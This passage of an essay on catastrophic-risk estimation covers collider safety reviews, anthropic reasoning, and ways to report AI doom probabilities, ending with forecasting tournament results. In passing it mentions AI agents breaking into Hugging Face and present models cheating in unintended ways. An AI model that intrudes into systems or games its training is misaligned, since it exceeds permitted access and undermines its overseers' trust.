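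In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in *American Weekly* that Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 that would yield such a figure. He asked Hans Bethe, a leading theorist at Los Alamos, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he probably did give the figure, and that he regarded a risk of about that size as the most he could accept in wartime.

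In 1979, after the nuclear powers had tested hundreds of bombs, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory worked out what it would take to ignite the oceans. Seawater would need about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

Los Alamos was right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 it badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in the Marshall Islands. The designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the break-up of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. According to Ord and colleagues, that reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The error shows that expert physicists who know the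 stakes can still be wrong by a factor of two or more about something they designed themselves, although it did not concern atmospheric ignition.

### What the Moon's survival ruled out

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some members of the public feared it would destroy the world, so the laboratory commissioned a review. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways this might happen. The first was a black hole, but they found that gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to form one. The second was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have already produced about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable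 collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and RHIC would add only 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>.

The third possibility took more work. A strangelet is a hypothetical speck of matter containing strange quarks, and a dangerous one would convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter. That could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, tiny lumps of it lasted long enough, those lumps had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues had theoretical reasons to doubt all four conditions, which they considered sufficient. Since nobody could calculate the properties of strange matter exactly, they also used the Moon as a check. Cosmic rays have been hitting its bare surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

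Kent noticed that the first version of their review overstated what the Moon's survival showed. If RHIC were certain to make a killer strangelet, then on the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon and almost certainly destroyed it. If RHIC had only a one-in-10,000 chance of making one, then on the same assumptions, cosmic rays would have made one on the Moon, on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore excellent evidence against a near-certain disaster but very little evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk. The reviewers had described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and Kent suspects that they had confused the two cases.

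After Kent's criticism, they dropped that description, refined the most cautious bound to one in 100,000 and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. As Kent understands it, the US government had by then authorised the collider based partly on the first version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used the rate at which stars explode to obtain a tighter bound. They put the risk over RHIC's ten years at less than two in 100 million and added that running the machine for 500 million years would be safe. But that bound is equivalent to two in a billion a year, which adds up to 100% over 500 million years. Kent also multiplied the bounds by the six billion people then alive. The ten-year bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the reviewers' most cautious bound allows up to 60,000.

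He stressed that these are upper limits, not estimates. All the evidence was consistent with the zero risk that accepted theory implied. A bound gives only the largest risk that the observations don't rule out, and only if its assumptions hold. Dar and colleagues reach their bound in about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the overall chance of error is 0.3%, more than a million times the paper's upper limit on the yearly risk. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent argued that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is far from negligible when the error could destroy the planet, so a second group should be assigned to look for flaws.

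### Is it reassuring that we are still here?

Five years after RHIC began running, in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out another gap. Nobody lives on a planet that a catastrophe has sterilised, so everyone who looks back will find that their own planet has survived, whether such catastrophes are rare or common.

Suppose, for illustration, that a planet's history consists of ten long periods, and the chance of sterilisation in each is either 1% or 50%. A planet has a 90% chance of surviving all ten in the first case and a 0.1% chance in the second. If our survival counts as ordinary evidence, it favours the 1% risk over the 50% risk by a factor of about 900. If it doesn't count, because no observer could find that their own planet had been sterilised, the likelihood ratio is 1 and our survival doesn't help us tell which risk is correct.

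Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this problem. The other planets in the solar system still have their normal masses, and astronomers can see very old stars, so strangelets and black holes can't be destroying worlds often. But a change in empty space would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. For this case they used the date the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were common, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated with 99.9% confidence that these catastrophes strike a given planet less than once in a billion years, on average. Since nature produces dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion a year.

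In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied the same idea to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that no survivor could observe, and concluded that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate such dangers.

Thomas accepts part of this. Suppose supervolcanoes erupt in half of all ages, and each eruption has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Survivors will find eruptions in only a third of past ages, because the deadliest ones left nobody to record them. But a planet with that many eruptions rarely has any survivors, so their survival is evidence of a lower rate. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, and that the survivors should take the record at face value and estimate a third. He imagines a Martian watching Earth from safety. She would treat its long survival as evidence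 that eruptions are rare, and he argues that people on Earth should do the same.

*A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow against several replies and argues that the climate may be more fragile than its long stability suggests. I think Thomas is right about dangers that have been present all along, because a more dangerous universe makes our existence less likely. But neither side's answer offers much reassurance about superintelligence. The Earth has been exposed to cosmic rays for billions of years but never to superintelligence, so its history can't be used to estimate how often superintelligence would cause a disaster. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound doesn't generally cover disasters that become possible only after people invent the technology for them.

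### Three arguments for one collider

The review of RHIC had dismissed the risk of black holes because gravity was too weak. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the review's assumptions. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at short distances, and CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might be able to make tiny black holes.

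In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave several arguments, each of which would still work if the previous one failed. They began with Stephen Hawking's theory that black holes evaporate, which implies that one made at the LHC would vanish in about 10<sup>-27</sup> seconds. Nobody had observed this evaporation, so they then assumed, for the sake of argument, that it doesn't happen.

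Cosmic rays should then be making stable black holes too, but those would move at close to the speed of light and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made by two colliding beams could be slow enough to stay. Most black holes made by cosmic rays would start with an electric charge, though, and a charged one would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. This argument fails only if the black holes lose their charge, but the process that removes the charge follows the same quantum principles as evaporation, which stable black holes are assumed not to undergo.

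Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this strange combination was possible. A neutral black hole could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop it. The outcome depends on the distance at which gravity starts to behave normally. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the lifetime of the solar system to grow dangerous inside the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous distance is left. Wherever they were unsure, they assumed the worst, such as the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

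Backup arguments greatly reduce model uncertainty if their mistakes are independent. Three such arguments that each have a 1% chance of failing will all fail one time in a million. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that ruins all three, such as a false belief about gravity, the chance that they all fail rises to about one in a thousand. Kent had warned of this in the case of RHIC, where the observational bounds relied on some of the same theory as the other arguments.

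CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that there was no basis for concern. Ord and colleagues admired its layered argument but did not think it should settle the matter. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that it was. A physicist might reply that a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make the world more dangerous, and that 0.15% is still a high estimate for the chance of an unknown law of nature that would destroy the Earth but not the stars. That reply is plausible, but it is a judgement about unknown physics that no calculation in the review can support. The LHC has since run without disaster, but it probably would have even if the risk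 had been one in a thousand.

### What superintelligence lacks

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew enough about nuclei to be sure that they were overstating the heat when they pessimistically assumed that every collision caused a reaction. Someone analysing superintelligence can assume the worst about an AI's goals, but then she has assumed the answer, as with the restraints in Kovarik and colleagues' models. She has no well-tested theory that would let her be pessimistic about one step and still show that the whole is safe.

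She also has no natural precedent to study. Collider physicists could use evidence from cosmic rays, which had already caused similar collisions many times, and asteroid researchers can learn from small impacts. Nobody knows of a planet where a superintelligence has arisen, so she has no past outcomes to examine.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from ordinary engineering only in degree. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no data from large trials either, and risk managers often have to derive rough probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements. That is a fair reason not to dismiss such probabilities altogether. But the shuttle engineers could study the real component they were worried about, and even a difference of degree affects how much weight an argument deserves.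 A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument contains a hidden flaw was an optimistic estimate for particle physics, and it would be absurdly low for either side's argument about superintelligence.

The weaknesses in the collider reviews would matter at least as much for AI. Able physicists misread their own bound and corrected it only when an outsider made them. They didn't notice the problem of survivorship until the collider had been running for years. Both advocates of a project and protesters are prone to find the answer they want. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk and another attack the assessment, with each repeatedly criticising the other. AI companies and their critics could do this now, without waiting for a theory of superintelligence.

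### Two ways to report a probability

People who disagree about p(doom) may be reporting different things. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two norms for reporting probabilities in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Some people follow inside view norms and report what their model of the world implies. Others follow Knightian norms, named after the economist Frank Knight, and adjust the figure for flaws and gaps in their model that they can't identify. Someone following Knightian norms might be unable to imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating and still give cooperation a 20% chance, because she doesn't trust her imagination enough to rule it out.

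In Ngo's example, one person says the risk from AI is 90%, and the other replies that nobody can predict the future that well. The first says he has thought about it for a long time and sees hardly any way for humanity to survive. The second repeats that such confidence is impossible, and both get frustrated without ever discussing AI. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

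A listener could misunderstand either figure from the reader who corrected 99% to 52%. If she reports 99%, a listener who assumes she has already allowed for error will think her wildly overconfident. With a 5% fallback, a corrected figure of 99% would mean she saw at most about a 1% chance of a flaw in her argument, when she actually sees a 50% chance. If she reports 52%, a listener who takes it for the model's output may apply the same correction again and get 28.5%. A survey that averages corrected and uncorrected figures together combines answers to two different questions.

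Ngo recommends describing the model before giving a number. A statement such as "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" gives listeners something to examine, whatever discount they would apply. Anyone who gives a number should say whether it includes an allowance for unknown flaws. Ngo would base the size of that allowance on the support for the model, such as how long the person using it has worked on the question and how many of their predictions have come true.

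Better communication won't remove the whole disagreement. One commenter on the essay suspects that people often understand each other but differ over how much to distrust their models. Another points out that doubting a pessimistic model helps only if there is a reassuring estimate to fall back on. If the fallback estimate had been 50%, the reader's final estimate would have been 74.5% instead of 52%. A third finds his own uncertainty alarming, because an AI will be harder to align if researchers can't predict when it will come to understand its situation.

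Ngo's ideal report would give separate percentages for true, false and unknown. For the reader with the 99% argument, these would be 49.5% doom, 0.5% survival and 50% unknown. In practice, he says, people usually add the unknown part to "false", and they choose which answer counts as "true" based on who they think has the burden of proof. So she might report a 49.5% chance of doom if she thinks the pessimists have to prove their case, and 99.5% if she thinks the optimists do. This inconsistency is partly why he advises against reporting credences at all on subjects like this.

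## Choosing between a single probability, a range and no number

The reader who gave the 99% argument an even chance of being sound could report her view as 52%. She could report a range from 5%, her figure if the argument is unsound, to 99%, her figure if it is sound. Or she could take Ngo's advice and describe the argument without giving a figure. Each of these answers has serious defenders and gives her listeners a different impression of what she knows.

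### One number, because people have to choose anyway

The philosophers Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held that a person's credence is the price at which she would take either side of a bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. For example, if a ticket pays $100 when it rains, and she would buy it at any price up to $30 and sell it at any price above that, her credence in rain is 30%.

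Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but other choices can also imply a probability. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if some danger is real, but do nothing if it is not. A minister who cares only about the average cost should buy it if she thinks the danger is more than 3% likely. If she turns it down because she considers the probability unknowable, she has still acted as if it were below 3%. A defender of single numbers would prefer that she state her figure so that other people could dispute it.

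The probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Someone who gave both rain and no rain a 60% probability would pay $60 for a ticket on each, spending $120 on a pair that is certain to pay $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. It shows that precise credences must be consistent, but not that anyone must have them.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, tries to show that she must. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. Asked how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste, most people would want to give a range, perhaps 10% to 80%. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person never would. He offers two bets, one straight after the other:

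- Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it is not.
- Bet B wins $15 if the next object is toothpaste and loses $10 if it is not.

Suppose bet A loses $10 if a certain item comes out of a bag and wins $15 if it doesn't, while bet B wins $15 if the item comes out and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both bets makes $5 either way. A person who assigns the item a single probability takes A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she always takes at least one. If she instead gives a range of 10% to 80%, the average value of A could be anything from a $5 loss to a $12.50 gain, and that of B anything from a $7.50 loss to a $10 gain. If she may refuse any bet whose value is unclear, she may refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5. She could avoid this by betting as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range, but then she would bet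 exactly like someone who had given 45% in the first place.

She can avoid refusing both bets by comparing whole plans, because she knows that both bets are coming. Taking both is worth $5 at every probability in her range, from 10% to 80%, so it beats refusing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers found rules for choosing with ranges that forbid refusing both bets, and that Elga accepted this in an erratum. Even if no such rule existed, that would be a problem about how to choose, and would not show that her evidence about the bag supports one exact figure.

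Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives a more practical argument for single numbers. Suppose engineers conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the three probabilities are very different. "Unlikely" can also mean either a 5% or a 25% chance, and space agencies would plan differently for each. Percentages let the engineers distinguish a hundred levels of probability instead of four or five.

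Critics object that giving a number implies knowledge the speaker lacks. Alexander answers with three cases: a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying how. The right probability for heads is 50% in each case, although the speaker knows a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. Alexander says that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

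He adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people object to this, which he takes as a sign that they do know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But complete ignorance does not determine a number, because the 50% depends on how the speaker divides up the possibilities. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes an urn of marbles of unknown colours. Someone who divides the possibilities into "black" and "not black" gives black 50%, while someone who uses the eleven basic colour words of English gives it one in eleven. In the same way, "doom or no doom" gives doom 50%, and "extinction, disempowerment or neither" gives extinction 33%.

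Alexander's best evidence for using single probabilities comes from forecasters who are good at estimating them. When Samotsvety, a highly rated forecasting team, gives many events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. An oil trader who relied on the team's probability that a president would be impeached would do better over time than one who used some other number. If critics insist that such a number isn't a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. He puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

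Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that the new name does not help. The trader can trust the 17% because the team has tested its judgement on many similar questions, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. If the 20% is only a rough guide, people should stop multiplying it by the number of lives at stake, and if it is a serious input to policy, it has to meet a serious standard. This demand is too strict for small decisions. Gowers would still have had a good reason to give up some evenings if his 0.1% had been ten times too high. The objection is fair when the decision depends on the figure being about right.

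### A range, because the evidence does not pick out a number

Imprecise probability represents a person's belief with a set of credences instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise credence that the evidence allows and updates it by Bayes' rule. The person holds a definite view only where all the members agree. Suppose the least worried member puts doom at 1% and the most worried at 30%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves them to about 3% and 56%. The person can now say that the probability of doom is above 2%, but not whether it is above 50%.

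A range can also distinguish between cases that would get the same single probability. One coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed. Someone who uses single probabilities would put the chance of heads at 50% for both. Someone who uses ranges can say 50% for the first coin and 0% to 100% for the second.

Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference appears as soon as new evidence arrives. Suppose the precise reasoner began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. A toss that lands heads then moves her credence from 50% to 67% for the untested coin, but only to 50.5% for the tested one. Philosophers call a credence's resistance to new evidence its "resilience". A person with a single credence can therefore tell others how much evidence she has by also saying how far a given result would move it.

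Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, thinks this still leaves out the possibility of suspending judgement. His example is someone deciding whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would lower or raise existential risk. A pause could give safety researchers time to catch up, but it could also come too early to be useful, or bind careful developers while careless ones carry on. After a lot of thought, she cannot say which effect is more likely. If forced to choose, she would say campaigning lowers the risk, but the answer feels arbitrary to her.

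DiGiovanni has a test for whether she is undecided or puts the probability at 50%. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter in favour of a pause, and she gives their opinion a little weight. Suppose the total rises to 40,000. If she had thought the two effects exactly equally likely, this small extra support would tip her towards the pause. It does not, and DiGiovanni thinks it need not.

This also gives him an answer to the argument about the minister. A choice reveals a credence only if the person chose by weighing up expected results. Someone who is undecided about the distant effects of two options can choose on other grounds, such as a duty to stop harm that is happening now. Nor does the success of precise forecasts in geopolitics settle the matter for DiGiovanni. It may show that two digits are informative there, but it does not show how many are informative for a world with superintelligence.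 (He offers the pause as an illustration and is not sure that people should suspend judgement about it.)

Most people already accept some imprecision in probabilities. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend saying that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Almost everyone would find that silly, so he thinks the disagreement is over how much imprecision a given question calls for. But a forecaster who can't say why she chose 15% over 12% will also struggle to say why her range stops at 3% and not at 2%. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are partly arbitrary, and argues only that a range is less arbitrary than a single number.

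### Ranges that never narrow, and ranges that widen

A coin of unknown bias lands heads 500 times and tails 500 times. Almost anyone would put the chance of heads on the next toss close to 50%. Yet Vallinder shows that a person who started with a completely open range, from 0% to 100%, ends with the same range. The committee that represents this person's range includes members so stubborn that a thousand tosses hardly affect them. One member might start at 90%, as sure of it as if he had already seen ten million tosses, and after the thousand real ones he would still be at 89.996%.

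James M. Joyce, a philosopher who defends ranges, accepts this result. He thinks that a person who really knows nothing about a coin also does not know what she should learn from its tosses. Others would remove the members of the set that barely respond to evidence. If every member starts between 10% and 90%, with no more confidence than ten earlier tosses would justify, the thousand tosses bring them all to between 49.6% and 50.4%. But the evidence gives no reason to choose ten rather than another number. Vallinder points out that people adopted ranges to avoid going beyond their evidence, and that every such restriction goes beyond it again. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise credences does not have the problem.

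The objection matters less for superintelligence than it seems to. If the committee's credences in doom run from 1% to 99% and all its members agree that some evidence is 1,000 times as likely under doom, the range shrinks to between 91% and 99.999%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the range unchanged, just as it would a single credence.

More information can also make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. For example, suppose one person's committee consists of the two readers who both put doom at 10% before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the news, her credence is exactly 10%. After it, the first member is at 25% and the second at 5%. Had there been no break-in, the same assumptions would have left the first at 5% and the second at 13%. So she knows in advance that her range will widen whether or not the break-in happens. This is not a defect,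 because the wider range reflects a disagreement that their shared 10% had hidden.

Critics also complain that ranges leave too many choices open. If a pause is the better choice at some probabilities in the range and the worse choice at others, a decision-maker needs a further rule for choosing. DiGiovanni accepts this and sees no reason to invent a firmer belief just to make choosing easier.

### Belief and plausibility

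Andrew Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he proposes asking separately how strong the evidence is on each side and how much is missing. He imagines someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

Suppose a player has seen three sides of a six-sided die, and only one of them has a star. The evidence supports a confidence of 1/6 that she will roll a star, which Lohn calls belief. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known not to have one. The gap between the two values comes from the three sides she has not seen. If she has to name a single probability, she might assume that the unseen sides are like the seen ones and say 1/3.

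An expert applying this method to AI divides a total of 1 among support for doom, support for safety, and an uncommitted part that stands for ignorance. Suppose she gives 0.1 to doom and 0.3 to safety and leaves 0.6 uncommitted. Her belief in doom is the support she gives it, 0.1. Its plausibility is 1 minus the support for safety, or 0.7. Lohn gets a single probability by dividing the support for doom by the combined support for doom and safety, which gives 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

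| Case | Support for | Support against | Uncommitted | Belief | Plausibility | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Doom, with much unknown | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Doom, with nothing unknown | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Doom, with almost everything unknown | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

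The last three experts would all answer "25%" in a survey. Lohn's formula ignores the uncommitted part, which has the same effect as dividing it in proportion to the known evidence. Splitting an uncommitted 0.6 evenly would instead give 40%.

The method can also show where people disagree. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same belief in doom, 0.0005, if the sceptics assigned 0.4995 to safety and the concerned group assigned only 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the case for safety. Lohn does not think this happened, because the groups' stated reasons suggest they also disagreed about the case for doom. But nobody had asked them the questions that would settle it.

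When Lohn combines experts' answers, the result depends heavily on what the experts meant. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are undecided about the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined belief in catastrophe rises to 32%, because each has some reason to expect it and neither has any reason against it. If they instead assign the remainder to safety, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between them as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming and warns against always treating belief and plausibility as the lower and upper limits of a probability.

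The die example makes the method look more solid than it is for AI. "Half unknown" has a clear meaning for a die because we know it has six sides. An expert who leaves 0.6 uncommitted on superintelligence is guessing at how much she has not thought of, because nobody can count the considerations that bear on it. Lohn grants that these figures are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. His two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against, would still be useful if the experts answered them in words.

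### No number, because nothing supports one

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. She can argue inductively, from the frequency of similar events. She can argue deductively, from a theory of how the outcome comes about. Or she can offer a subjective estimate and ask the sceptic to trust her judgement because it has been good before.

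Inductive estimates get weaker as the past cases become less similar to the event being predicted. Past coin tosses are excellent evidence about future ones. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might differ by 20% depending on which records the insurer uses, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

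In their example of deduction, Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, so the only uncertainty is which bust contains it. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but even if the comparison were right, it would not show whether people could control the system.

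The remaining option is to rely on a trusted judge, but no judge has a track record on events like this one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published figures are guesses. They largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they object to using them in public policy.

One reader replied in the comments that the uncertainty applies to both sides. The essay itself claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and no frequency, theory or proven judge supports that claim either. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. If so, the natural response is a range that widens as the past cases become less similar, and they have not shown how dissimilar the cases must be before forecasters should give no estimate.

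According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that not every argument has a probability people can put a number on. That same year, Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely each one is.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the list of possible outcomes from frontier AI is incomplete. A regulator worried that a new drug might damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and only needs to find out how often the drug causes it. Many of the harms that AI could cause have never happened, and nobody has imagined them, so a forecaster cannot divide 100% among the possible outcomes without knowing them all.

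Suppose an analyst lists three separate routes to extinction and gives each one a probability of 1%, for a total of 3%. If the routes she missed add up to another 2%, the true total is 5%, and if they add up to 20%, it is 23%. She can't tell from her list which is right. She can complete the list by adding "some other route", but the figure for that entry will be a guess, and it may be larger than all the others combined.

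This is a good reason to distrust totals built up route by route. It is a weaker objection to someone who estimates extinction directly, because "humanity dies out by 2100" and "humanity does not" cover every case. She may be able to judge the outcome without listing the routes to it, as one can expect Stockfish to win without predicting its moves. She would still need evidence for that judgement. People may also have overlooked ways to save the world.

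Carpenter and colleagues still want numbers. They want one team to write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and an independent team of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. Repeating the two-team process would identify catastrophes that nobody had imagined before, though nobody would know how many were left.

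### What the listener hears

People often mistake a single figure for a measurement. Cosmos Institute gives the example of an investment strategist who told CNBC that the chance of AI destroying humanity by mid-century was 50/50. A viewer could easily assume that this figure was calculated, when it reflects only how sure the strategist feels. Digits make the mistake more likely, since "17%" sounds more like a result than "about one in six".

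People can still understand a precise figure vaguely. While chairing the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say 15% is about a thousand times as high as any figure they would call optimistic. They complain that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

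They propose dropping the numbers, and they praise the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk for its bluntness in this respect, though they disagree with its content. But when people use only words, they can agree without noticing that they mean different things. A minister who hears that extinction is "a serious possibility" can't tell whether the speaker means 1% or 40%, and two speakers who both use the phrase may not know what the other means by it.

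People given a range tend to pick one end of it. If an expert's belief is 0.1 and her plausibility is 0.7, a newspaper can report the risk as "up to 70%" or "as little as 10%", depending on whether its editors are worried. Plausibility is especially easy to misread. The expert in the last row of the table has a plausibility of 0.997, which means that she has almost no evidence against disaster. She has even less evidence for it, yet she seems to be predicting it. Lohn expects that large plausibility figures may push governments towards more aggressive action. If that happens because officials mistake them for probabilities, the method will have caused the kind of confusion it was meant to clear up.

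### Reporting a best guess with its basis

These positions are closer in practice than in theory. Alexander invites listeners to ask what lies behind a number, Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with a clear account of the process and the evidence, and DiGiovanni's undecided campaigner can still name her best guess if somebody insists. A forecaster can satisfy most of what they ask for by giving four things together: the number or range, what it rests on, what would change it, and how far. Here is an invented example:

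Suppose a company trains a superintelligence with the methods and safeguards of December 2026. I put the chance that AI systems then kill everyone within ten years at between 5% and 25%, or 15% if I have to give one number. The 25% comes from an argument that training gives an AI aims its makers did not choose. I would say 5% if that argument were unsound, and I can't tell whether it is. The best evidence for it is that present models sometimes cheat in ways nobody intended, and the best evidence against it is that some kinds of training have improved models' behaviour in situations the training did not cover. Nobody has evidence from systems that could have overpowered people. By the end of 2028 I expect to know whether developers can predict how each new model will misbehave before they test it. I think there is a 35% chance that they will fail, which would raise my single estimate to 26%.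 If they succeed, I will lower it to 9%.

A listener can do more with this than with a bare "15%". She can see that the range comes from doubt about one argument, and that the 15% gives that argument a 35% chance of being sound. If she thinks it is almost certainly sound, she can move towards 25% and keep the rest of the forecast. She can also check the forecaster's arithmetic, because 35% of 26 plus 65% of 9 is about 15.

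The last two figures also show how much the forecaster expects to learn. They follow from assuming a 60% chance of failure if doom is coming and a 30% chance if it is not. The same assumption would move the whole range to 10–40% if developers fail and to 3–16% if they succeed.

The 5%, 60% and 30% are all still guesses. Setting them out doesn't make them more accurate, but it lets other people replace the ones they disagree with. It also commits the forecaster to revising her estimate in light of what happens. If developers have failed by the end of 2028 and she still says 15%, her listeners can ask why she did not go up to 26%.

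## Judging whose forecast deserves trust

Few ministers or voters can check every forecaster's reasoning on a subject this technical, even when forecasters explain it. It is easier to check how often each forecaster has been right before. Philip Tetlock showed that this works in politics and economics, where many questions resolve within a year or two. His research identified superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Nobody has such a record in forecasting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy is slow. Karger and Tetlock then helped run a tournament with special rules.

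### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other dangers to humanity. They wrote down forecasts and reasons, then revised both in discussion with teammates. The institute gave prizes for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy, hoping that people who knew the subject and people who forecast well would bring each other round. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians for extinction caused by AI, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive:

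| Chance that AI causes extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

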